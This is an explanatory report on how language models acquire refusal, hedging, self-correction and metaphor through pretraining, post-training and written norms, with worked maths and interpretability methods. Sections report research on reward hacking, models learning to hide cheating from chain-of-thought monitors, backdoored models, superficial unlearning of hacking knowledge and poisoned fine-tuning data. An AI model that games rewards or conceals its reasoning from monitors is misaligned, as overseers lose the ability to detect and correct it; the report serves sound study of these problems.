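# How language models come to refuse, hedge, correct themselves and use metaphor without programmed rules

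## What is written in a language model and what is learned

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, calculating at each step how likely every possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They decline some requests, soften uncertain claims, correct mistakes partway through an answer and carry a metaphor through several sentences. In older software, a programmer had to write a rule for each such behaviour. Language models learn these behaviours in training, when an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits a very large body of text and, later, a smaller set of examples and ratings.

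### One request, two systems

Suppose someone asks two chatbots, "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" One of them runs on a script. Its programmer has listed forbidden phrases, including "pick the lock", and written a reply to go with them. The program finds the phrase and prints "I cannot help with that request." It would print the same reply to an apprentice locksmith asking how to pick the lock on a practice board, but it would let through "How do I get past my neighbour's door without a key?" Anyone reading the script can find the line that caused the refusal.

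ELIZA, usually considered the world's first chatbot, followed written rules, though these were for making conversation, not policing it. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the whole procedure. The program scanned a sentence for keywords, chose the one with the highest rank and tried the templates attached to it. One template for "you" matched any sentence with "you" and, somewhere after it, "me". Applied to "It seems that you hate me", it isolated "hate", and a reply rule inserted that word into a fixed sentence to produce "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum wanted readers to see the program as "a mere collection of procedures, each quite comprehensible". Readers can still examine it, because researchers found an original printout in his archives at MIT and got the program running again (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

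A chatbot that runs on a language model generates its replies, including refusals, instead of looking them up in a list of phrases. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Some of the probability goes to "I", which could begin "I can't help with that", and some goes to "Sure", which would probably begin a set of instructions. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

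Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025), in *SDialog*, measured the probabilities of the first token in replies from Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. On a set of harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at only 0.26, because harmless answers begin in many different ways. This pattern is strong enough to provide a rough way of detecting harmful requests. The method in *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) adds up the probabilities of openings such as "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I", and flags a prompt when the total passes a threshold.

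The first token of the reply is a convenient sign of refusal, but the outcome is sometimes determined earlier. Many recent models write a passage of reasoning before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mainly on prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The opening sentence of the reasoning largely determined whether the model refused, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to consistently different results.

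### What people write

People write a good deal of the system. The program code is the smallest part. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* put it at a few screens for the GPT models of 2023. The code sets the architecture, which is the arrangement and sizes of the mathematical operations. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Solar Open 2 has 48 layers, a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token position. Designers choose figures like these, and the resulting network has 250 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when the model is in use.

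One design decision can call a great many weights into being. The developers of another model added 32,000 tokens to its vocabulary. Each new token needed a row of 2,688 numbers in two separate tables, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the resulting sum:

$$2 \times 32{,}000 \times 2{,}688 = 172{,}032{,}000$$

The developers decided how many numbers there would be, and training had to find their values.

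People also write the training objective, the score that training is meant to improve. In pretraining, the long first stage, the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the token that comes next in a text. In post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant, the score depends on example conversations, ratings and rewards.

The company also places a text called the system prompt ahead of each conversation. The one in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) ("System prompts of Claude Fable 5") contains several pages of plain English about weapons, medical questions, tone and many other subjects. No program looks up rules in it, though it resembles a rulebook. The model processes it as tokens, just as it does the user's message, and any effect it has comes through the weights.

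An example in a system prompt can work almost like a script. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes one that Anthropic added for the later model Fable 5.1, in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The sample answer begins "That's Sonic, so I can't put him on the banner" and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, he got nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. Developers do not always want such close imitation. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had cut 80 percent of the system prompt for Claude Code, its programming tool. An Anthropic employee explained that examples tend to constrain the newer models.

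Companies also publish norms for their models. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully match the document. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and training cannot cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which it uses at various stages of training, partly to generate example conversations. Most of the constitution is not a list of rules, since Anthropic generally prefers "good values and judgment" to strict rules and keeps firm prohibitions for a few high-stakes cases.

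Finally, a company can put a separate filter around the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that automated classifiers check every request to the Fable models and can redirect it to a less capable model. We may therefore learn nothing about the model itself from a blocked request. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, but approved organisations get Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards. A toxicology question that sets off the filter on Fable 5 could therefore reach identical weights through Mythos 5.

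The filter is also partly written and partly learned. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems. To make them less sensitive to biology, staff rewrote a collection of rules, created new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to another model fell by about 85 percent.

The remaining part of the model is its weights, which nobody writes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how they are learned. Researchers don't know which values would be good, so they start with random ones and have the model predict the next word of some text. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Developers sometimes save work by starting from an older model's weights,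 as Solar Open 2's developers did in part. A researcher with access to the finished model can read every value. But the values do not explain the model's behaviour the way ELIZA's script explains ELIZA's, and they help little in predicting its answer to a new prompt.

### From a prompt to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer processes the lock-picking request as follows.

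The software cuts the text into tokens, and each token picks out one row of a learned table. That row is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Solar Open 2, and it starts off the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running vector which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of layer $\ell$ as a sum, here in slightly simpler symbols:

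$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

The vector $h_{\ell-1}$ comes from the layer below, attention contributes $a_\ell$, and a feed-forward block contributes $f_\ell$. Because each layer only adds to the stream, later layers can still use what earlier ones put there.

Attention moves information between positions using learned matrices, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists as query, key and value matrices. At the last position of the prompt, the query matrix turns the residual vector into a query. The key and value matrices give every position up to that point a key, which is compared with the query, and a value, which is passed on if the two match well. Information about "neighbour's" can therefore reach the last position, where the model has to produce its first word. The feed-forward block then works on each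 position separately, passing the vector through a large set of simple units, called neurons, and adding the result to the stream.

Activations are all the numbers that the network computes as it processes a prompt. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights are the same for a question about lock-picking and a request for a cake recipe.

Designs vary in the details. Some of the models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) replace part of the attention with versions that need less computation, and some split the feed-forward block into many "experts" and use only a few at a time. Solar Open 2 does both, and uses about 15 billion of its 250 billion weights for each token.

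After the last layer, one more learned matrix converts the final vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be any positive or negative numbers. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one.

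An invented case with only three tokens shows how sensitive the result is to a single score. If "I" has a score of 6, "Sure" a score of 3 and "Here" a score of 2, their probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the score of "I" drops to 2, its probability falls to 0.21 and that of "Sure" rises to 0.58, so the model goes from almost certainly refusing to probably giving instructions.

The software then samples a token or, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) notes, may simply take the most probable one. It appends the token and repeats the computation. A whole reply of $n$ tokens has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its steps:

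$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

These steps can produce "I can't help with that" or a polite refusal in quite different words. Unlike a scripted chatbot, which stores a single refusal sentence, a language model has only weights that make some sequences of words much more likely than others.

### What "emergent" means

In this report, a behaviour is emergent if training produced it and nobody specified it as a rule. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published in ChatGPT's first months, describes the system's behaviours as "learned from a broad range of data, not programmed explicitly".

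"Emergent" here means that no one programmed the behaviour, and an emergent behaviour can be fully intended. Developers usually want polite refusals. OpenAI's human reviewers rated sample outputs using written guidance, such as an instruction not to complete requests for illegal content, and the model generalised from the ratings. No one wrote the procedure by which the network recognises an illegal request and produces a refusal.

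An experiment in *Refusal Tokens* (2024) comes about as close to a hand-made switch for refusal as training allows. Researchers put one marker token in front of every refusal in the training data and a different one in front of every ordinary answer. After training, a reply that began with the refusal marker was very likely to continue as a refusal, and developers could use the marker's probability to adjust how readily the model refused. The model still had to learn the link between marker and refusal, so the link was not guaranteed to hold every time.

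Emergent behaviour can still be explained. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports part of the mechanism by which one Claude model declines questions about people it has no information on, although the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Emergent behaviour can also develop gradually. Some researchers use "emergent" for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which is a separate claim with its own evidence.

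### Four behaviours

Developers target refusal, hedging, self-correction and metaphor to quite different degrees. The June 2026 system prompt for Claude Fable 5 touches on all four, and each instruction specifies a result but not how to produce it, which depends on the model's weights.

| Behaviour | Example | Instruction in the prompt, paraphrased | What the instruction leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
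| Refusal | Asked for a copy of a bank's login page to collect passwords, the model declines and offers to explain how to spot one. | Do not write malicious code, spoof websites included, whatever the stated reason. | How to recognise such a request when the user describes it innocently |
| Hedging | "I think the bridge opened in 1932, but check the year." | Say so when not certain that a recalled fact is true. | How to tell a reliable recollection from an unreliable one |
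| Self-correction | "36 plus 28 is 54. No, I forgot to carry the one, so it is 64." | Own mistakes and work to fix them. | How to detect that an answer is wrong |
| Metaphor | Asked about inflation, the model compares savings to a leaking bucket, and two sentences later it writes about plugging the hole. | Explanations may use metaphors. | Which comparison fits, and how to keep it consistent |

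## How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

A system prompt can instruct a model to admit when it is unsure, but this works only because training has already given the model some ability to follow the instruction. Much of that ability comes from pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in text written by people.

### One step of pretraining

The software takes a passage and runs the model on it. At each position the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the passage itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the usual measure of error, called the loss or surprisal. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the text:

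$$L = -\log p_y$$

Here $y$ is the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, about 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

To reduce the loss, the software works out how it would respond to a small change in each weight. These responses make up the gradient. The calculation starts from the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. With the softmax formula written in, the loss becomes

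$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its slope with respect to the score of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i$$

The target $t_i$ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token, so the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the correct token's score goes up and each wrong token's score goes down in proportion to the probability the model gave it.

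Suppose the passage is a forum post that reads "I haven't checked, but the museum is perhaps closed on Mondays", and the model has processed it as far as "is". To keep the arithmetic short, imagine a vocabulary of three tokens and a final residual vector of only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$. The last matrix of the network has one row of weights for each token: $(0, 1)$ for "perhaps", $(1, 0)$ for "definitely" and $(0.5, -1)$ for "always". Multiplying a row by $h$ gives that token's score. The software then changes each row $w_i$ as follows:

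$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,(p_i - t_i)\,h$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It is 0.1 in this example, far larger than in real training, so that a single step has a visible effect.

| Token | Score before | Probability before | Gradient | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| perhaps | 1.00 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.38 | 0.388 |
| definitely | 2.00 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.67 | 0.518 |
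| always | 0.00 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.05 | 0.094 |

The row for "perhaps" has changed from $(0, 1)$ to about $(0.15, 1.08)$, and the loss has dropped from 1.41 to 0.95. "Always" has become very slightly more probable even though its score fell, because the score for "definitely" fell much more.

The same update also affects other sentences, by an amount that depends on their vectors. If "My memory is poor, but the library is" leads to the vector $(1.5, 1)$, which is close to the first vector, the score of "perhaps" after that sentence rises by 0.30, even though the sentence was not in the passage. If "The sign on the door says the library is" leads to $(1, -2)$, which is at right angles to the first vector, the score of "perhaps" after it does not change.

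The vectors also depend on weights in the layers below. For this passage, the loss would be lower if the first number in $h$ were smaller and the second larger. The backpropagation algorithm works out what each attention and feed-forward weight contributed to $h$, and the software adjusts those weights too. After training on many such passages, phrases like "I haven't checked" push the vector towards a region where "perhaps" scores well, although the procedure contains no rule about doubt or definition of it.

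Training stops raising the score of "perhaps" once the model predicts the word as often as writers use it. If writers use it 30 percent of the time in a certain kind of context, the average gradient on its score is $p - 0.3$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, and this reaches zero when $p$ is 0.3. The model therefore learns how often people hedge in such a context, including people who hedge too much. Whether its hedges match its own knowledge is a separate question, covered under hedging.

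### What predicting people requires

Human writing is full of apologies, hedges, retractions and figures of speech. Forum users add "Edit: I had the dates wrong" to their posts. Newspapers print corrections, banks write to say they cannot offer a loan, and sports reporters who call a match a storm often write later in the article that a player weathered it.

Words like "Unfortunately" and "Wait" are much easier to predict for a model whose activations reflect the situation described in the text. Suppose a letter opens "Thank you for applying. The panel enjoyed reading your work," and that "Unfortunately" starts one sentence in a thousand in ordinary text but one in five after an opening like this. A model that has learned the difference raises the word's probability from 0.001 to 0.2, which lowers its loss by $\log 200$, or about 5.3, when the word occurs. To get that improvement, the network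 has to detect that the letter answers an application and has not yet offered anything. Similarly, "Wait" is easier to predict after "17 times 6 is 112" if the activations indicate that the answer is wrong. The gradient strengthens the parts of the network that supply this kind of information, whether or not any developer thought of it.

According to Trott, trained models' predictions can vary with the discourse around a sentence and even with the implied mental states of characters in a story, though researchers still disagree about what to conclude from that.

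Language models learn simpler patterns first. Trott recounts a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and colleagues, who saved copies of small transformers, called checkpoints, throughout training. They compared each copy with n-gram models, an older type of language model that only counts how often a word has followed the previous few words. Around step 1,000, the transformers' predictions most resembled plain word frequencies. Later they most resembled models that count pairs of words, then runs of three, four and five. A transformer around step 1,000 would give "perhaps" about the same probability after "I haven't checked" as after anything else, so it could not yet have learned to hedge.

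By the end of pretraining, the base model can continue text in the style of many different writers. Given "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?", it might produce a stern reply, a set of instructions, or more questions like those posted on a forum.

### Turning a base model into an assistant

Post-training makes some of these continuations much more likely than others. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists typical components: instructions paired with responses, human preference data, examples of tool use, and reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning problems. Companies order and repeat the stages differently, but a common sequence starts with example conversations.

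At this stage, developers train the model on conversations in which an assistant answers well. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually counts only the assistant's tokens. If the assistant in these examples answers questions about obscure people with "I'm not sure", the gradient makes that reply more likely, just as it made "perhaps" more likely in the museum sentence. If the assistant politely declines to help with burglary, polite refusals become more likely, though refusal also has other sources in training.

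Examples show the model one acceptable answer, and often it is easier for people to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. In the next stage, raters therefore choose between pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number. A common formula turns two of these numbers, $r_1$ and $r_2$, into the probability that a rater prefers the first reply:

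$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

With rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is 0.73. The software adjusts the reward model until such predictions fit the raters' choices. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. In its simplest form, it changes the score of token $i$ at each step of a reply by

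$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,A\,(t_i - p_i)$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the token that the model itself wrote. This is the pretraining update multiplied by $A$, the advantage, which measures how much better the reply scored than the model's replies usually do. With a positive $A$, the model learns from its own reply as if it were a text to imitate. A negative $A$ makes the same tokens less likely. One value of $A$ typically covers the whole reply, so an excellent answer that contains a needless "perhaps" makes the needless "perhaps" more likely as well. If raters like cautious wording, or like confident wording, the model can acquire it without any instruction about tone.

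Developers often add a brake called a KL penalty. It reduces the reward when the model gives its reply a much higher probability, $\pi$, than an earlier version of the model would have given it, $\pi_0$:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{reply})}{\pi_0(\text{reply})}$$

The developers choose $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its earlier self.

For some tasks, a program can do the rating. It compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Google trained Deep Think on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and on a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. Pass-or-fail rewards don't specify a method, so if replies that stop to check a sum pass more often, checking becomes more common. This is one source of self-correction. But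 code can also pass by detecting the tests and printing the expected results, which researchers call reward hacking. Training strengthens this behaviour too, because it earns the same reward.

### How written norms get into the weights

Companies use documents such as a constitution or a model specification mainly to produce or judge training data. HackerNoon's *gemini a family of highly capable multimodal models responsible deployment*, a repost of part of Google's first Gemini report, describes an early version of the procedure. Policy experts and engineers wrote requests that might draw harmful answers, or had a language model write them from keywords. They ran Gemini on the requests and compared its answers side by side. Where they found risks, they created more example conversations by giving a language model variants of Google's content policy, which they called "constitutions", and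 having it revise answers and choose between them.

Suppose the draft answer to the lock-picking question gives full instructions. The revising model, with a policy on burglary in its input, rewrites the answer so that it declines and suggests phoning the neighbour. The developers then train on the question and the new answer with the ordinary next-token loss. The training example need not include the policy, which still affects the weights by influencing which tokens count as correct.

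When a user asks about locks, the finished model's input does not include the constitution unless somebody has also put the text into the prompt. Editing a rule in a scripted chatbot changes its next reply, but a company that edits a sentence in its constitution has to train the model again to get an effect. Even then, the effect depends on how the model generalises from the training examples, which is especially uncertain when the aim is to train a whole character.

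### What a penalty on reasoning taught a model

Rewards and penalties act on whatever the grader is shown. This matters for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because developers read that reasoning to check for cheating. In October 2026 Google published figures from a training run in which the grader was shown the reasoning, so training acted on it directly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training, while the solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of reward hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. The reasoning still mentioned most hacks at the end of training, but a developer who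 tracked only the hacking-related words would have thought that cheating was declining steeply.

The update rule may explain this. If the grader marked down replies whose reasoning mentioned a shortcut, those replies had a lower $A$. The model could have avoided the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it, but only the second option also kept the reward for passing the task.

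Google analysed one existing small run, which was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. However, there is some evidence that pressure on the reasoning was the cause. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, had already tested this kind of pressure by making a monitor of the reasoning part of the reward. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with more of it they kept cheating and their reasoning stopped revealing it.

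Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough to keep it honest. In toy experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalised models only when their final answer admitted to cheating, but the admission disappeared from their reasoning too. A likely explanation is that the same weights produce both. The KL penalty can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that open models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One guess is that the penalty kept the reasoning close to that of the earlier, honest model while the reward changed the answer.

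Developers can also accidentally apply training pressure to a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents at Anthropic make it harder to tell how well-behaved current models are. It adds that if developers use these models' reasoning to start training later models, those models could partly inherit the problem.

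### What later training changes inside the network

These results concern output, but researchers can also compare the network itself before and after later training, a method called model diffing. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this for open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model, which is one trained further on a smaller dataset, with the same neuron in its base version.

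The comparison is possible because an active neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which a neuron in layer 28 adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. By Shone and Dunlap's count, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer.

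In one case study, Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. They studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, for instance with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is in the prompt. They identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and used this work to build auditing methods that find such behaviour from the weights. If ordinary post-training works similarly, a model that learns to apologise to users would largely draw on what it had learned by predicting people's apologies.

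Their other case study looked at unlearning, which is later training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) ("Anthropic exposes AI's fake forgetting: change a few dozen of 460,000 neurons and hacking knowledge revives"), describes the test, which had 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Some models scored close to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing, when they had to pick a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

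Some methods seemed to leave the answer intact until late in the network and suppress it just before the output. They did this crudely, by taking certain neurons that had been active on all kinds of text and raising their activations to between 3 and 50 times the former level, or hundreds of times in one method. Other methods acted more like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text triggered a scrambling of the computation. For two methods, removing a single direction of change from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47 percent back to 72–84 percent. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons restored some of the suppressed answers.

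This fits a 2024 result that 新智元 cites. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. Later training can thus change how a model uses knowledge while leaving most of it in place.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* traced much of the effect of safety training to about 5 percent of neurons, which the paper calls safety neurons. It tested their influence by changing their activations while the model ran.

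It is less clear how much models deliberately trained to misbehave reveal about ordinary assistants. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves a strong bias in the activations, from which simple tools can identify the subject. The bias largely disappeared when they mixed some pretraining data into the narrow dataset. They suspect that overfitting causes it, and they warn that narrowly trained models may be an unrealistic stand-in for models with broad chat training. The same warning applies to the reuse of neurons, at least until someone shows it in a model that has gone through full post-training.

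### Why the training data do not reveal the cause

A developer who searches the training data and finds ten thousand polite refusals has found part of the explanation for a model's polite refusals, but the effect of each example also depends on the rest of the training. In the museum sentence, the gradient on "perhaps" was −0.755 the first time. If the same sentence came up again after the update, the gradient would be −0.612, and after a thousand similar sentences it might be close to zero.

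In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of reward hacking whose prompts all included the same instruction, roughly that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned responses about 7 percent of the time, much like a model without this training. They then diluted the bad examples with clean ones that had a normal prompt, until only 20 percent were bad. With the special instruction present, the rate of misaligned responses rose to 16 percent, and the responses themselves were worse. With a normal prompt, the rate did not change.

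Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad examples, the task and the special instruction always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with the bad behaviour, and training tends to link it to the task. The clean examples have the same kind of task without the bad behaviour, so adding them leads the model to link the behaviour to the instruction instead. The instruction can then bring out the behaviour on other tasks as well. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, but they show that an inspector could examine and test the bad examples alone, find almost no effect and be wrong about what they would do in a larger dataset.

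The finished weights do not show where a behaviour comes from either. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) points out that when a network learns to recognise cats, the ability is spread over its weights, with no single part containing it. The paper also cites a finding that changing one weight by about $10^{-10}$ before training can affect the result as much as starting again from new random values.

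Checkpoint studies give a reason to doubt that each model's behaviour is an accident of its starting point. Trott describes work on models trained on the same data in the same order but with different random starting weights. Their predictions converged, diverged, then slowly converged again, and this second convergence was clearest in the larger models. Trott found a similar pattern in preferences between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". If models with different starting weights end up with similar preferences, the similarity probably comes from the data, objective and architecture they share.

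Researchers can also use checkpoints to see whether a behaviour and a possible mechanism develop together. Trott and a colleague studied how models tell the animal in "friendly lamb" from the meat in "marinated lamb". The ability began to appear at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. At about the same time, in a very small model, some attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer, started to connect "lamb" with the word before it. The timing could have been a coincidence, so the researchers disabled these heads at every checkpoint. Early in training this made no difference because the ability had not yet developed. Later it hurt performance more than disabling randomly chosen heads did, but it never removed the ability completely. The damage was smaller in larger models, where several heads did overlapping work.

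## How researchers locate a behaviour inside a network

Trott's test of the attention heads behind "friendly lamb" began with a candidate already identified. To explain a refusal or a metaphor, researchers usually have to find candidates first, among hundreds of thousands of neurons and countless directions in which activations can vary. They compare activations to find them, then change the candidates to see whether the output changes too.

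### Comparing literal and metaphorical sentences

To test whether a model distinguishes metaphorical sentences from literal ones, a researcher might write pairs of sentences that share a verb, run the model on each sentence, and record the residual stream at the last token after one layer. The vectors below are invented and have two numbers each, while real residual vectors have thousands.

| Literal sentence | Activation | Metaphorical sentence | Activation |
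|---|---|---|---|
| The storm flooded the cellar. | (1, 2) | Complaints flooded the office. | (4, 3) |
| The pipe leaked for a week. | (2, 1) | The story leaked within a week. | (5, 2) |
| The bridge collapsed overnight. | (3, 3) | The talks collapsed overnight. | (6, 4) |

The simplest comparison subtracts the mean activation of the literal group, $L$, from that of the metaphorical group, $M$:

$$d = \frac{1}{n_M}\sum_{i \in M} h_i - \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i \in L} h_i = (5, 3) - (2, 2) = (3, 1)$$

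The researcher scores a sentence along this direction by multiplying its first number by three and adding its second. The literal sentences score 5, 7 and 12, and the metaphorical ones score 15, 17 and 22. A cutoff at 13, halfway between the two groups' mean scores, separates the groups.

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns its own direction from labelled activations. It gives the probability that a sentence is metaphorical as

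$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$ with the same "prediction minus target" rule used in pretraining, while the language model's weights stay fixed. After long training on these six sentences, the probe would rely almost entirely on the first number, with a cutoff near 3.5, because that leaves the widest gap between the groups. The mean difference still includes the second number because the groups differ there too.

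Researchers test a probe on held-out data, meaning sentences that played no part in its training. If the probe predicts the labels of those sentences accurately, the activations at that layer contain information about the label, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Accuracy on the training sentences isn't enough to show this, because with 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 sentences perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

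The held-out sentences should also include some that don't follow the accidental patterns in the training set. All three metaphors in the table have abstract subjects (complaints, a story, talks), and all three literal sentences have concrete ones, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting abstract subjects. Such a probe would mislabel "The meeting lasted an hour" as a metaphor, because the sentence is literal but has an abstract subject.

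Another control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. A probe can do this because a random network still passes on information about the words in its input. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

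### From reading to changing

A model may not use all the information in its activations. Suppose the layers above the one in the table ignore the first number, multiply the second by 2 and add the result to the score of a figurative next word. The probe would still be perfectly accurate, but the first number, which it relies on, would have no effect on what the model writes.

Steering can reveal this. The researcher adds a multiple of some vector to the activations while the model runs:

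$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Adding the mean difference with $\alpha = 1$ moves the activation for "The pipe leaked for a week" from (2, 1) to (5, 2) and raises the score of the figurative word by 2. If the researcher instead adds (3, 0), which points along the probe's direction, the activation becomes (5, 1). The probe now classifies the sentence as a metaphor, but the model's output stays the same.

If $\alpha$ is too large, steering in almost any direction will make a model write nonsense. Researchers often set it relative to the typical length of the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference in activations between a prompt that described a test and a matched prompt that did not. They added this difference at every layer, scaled to about a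 tenth of the typical activation length, a strength that had generally kept the text coherent.

A common control is to steer with a random vector of the same length. If that changes the behaviour just as much, the effect probably comes from disturbing the network rather than from the chosen direction. The invented network fails this control, because the vector (−1, 3), which is as long as (3, 1) and at right angles to it, still raises the figurative score by 6. The comparison is fairer in real networks, because in 4,096 dimensions a random vector typically has only about one sixty-fourth of its length along any given direction.

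The opposite experiment removes a direction from the activation, an operation called ablation:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

For "The story leaked within a week", this gives $(5, 2) - 1.7 \times (3, 1) = (-0.1, 0.3)$. The second number is now lower than in any of the literal sentences. Ablation sets the score along $d$ to 0, but literal sentences average 8, so the result is not really a literal version of the sentence. Some researchers avoid this by setting the score to an average value instead.

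Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Both tests can mislead. A vector that directly raises the score of the word "like" would fill the text with similes, even if the model normally selects a comparison many layers earlier and by different means. Ablating a mechanism that matters may change the behaviour little if other parts of the network do the same work, as some attention heads did in Trott's larger models.

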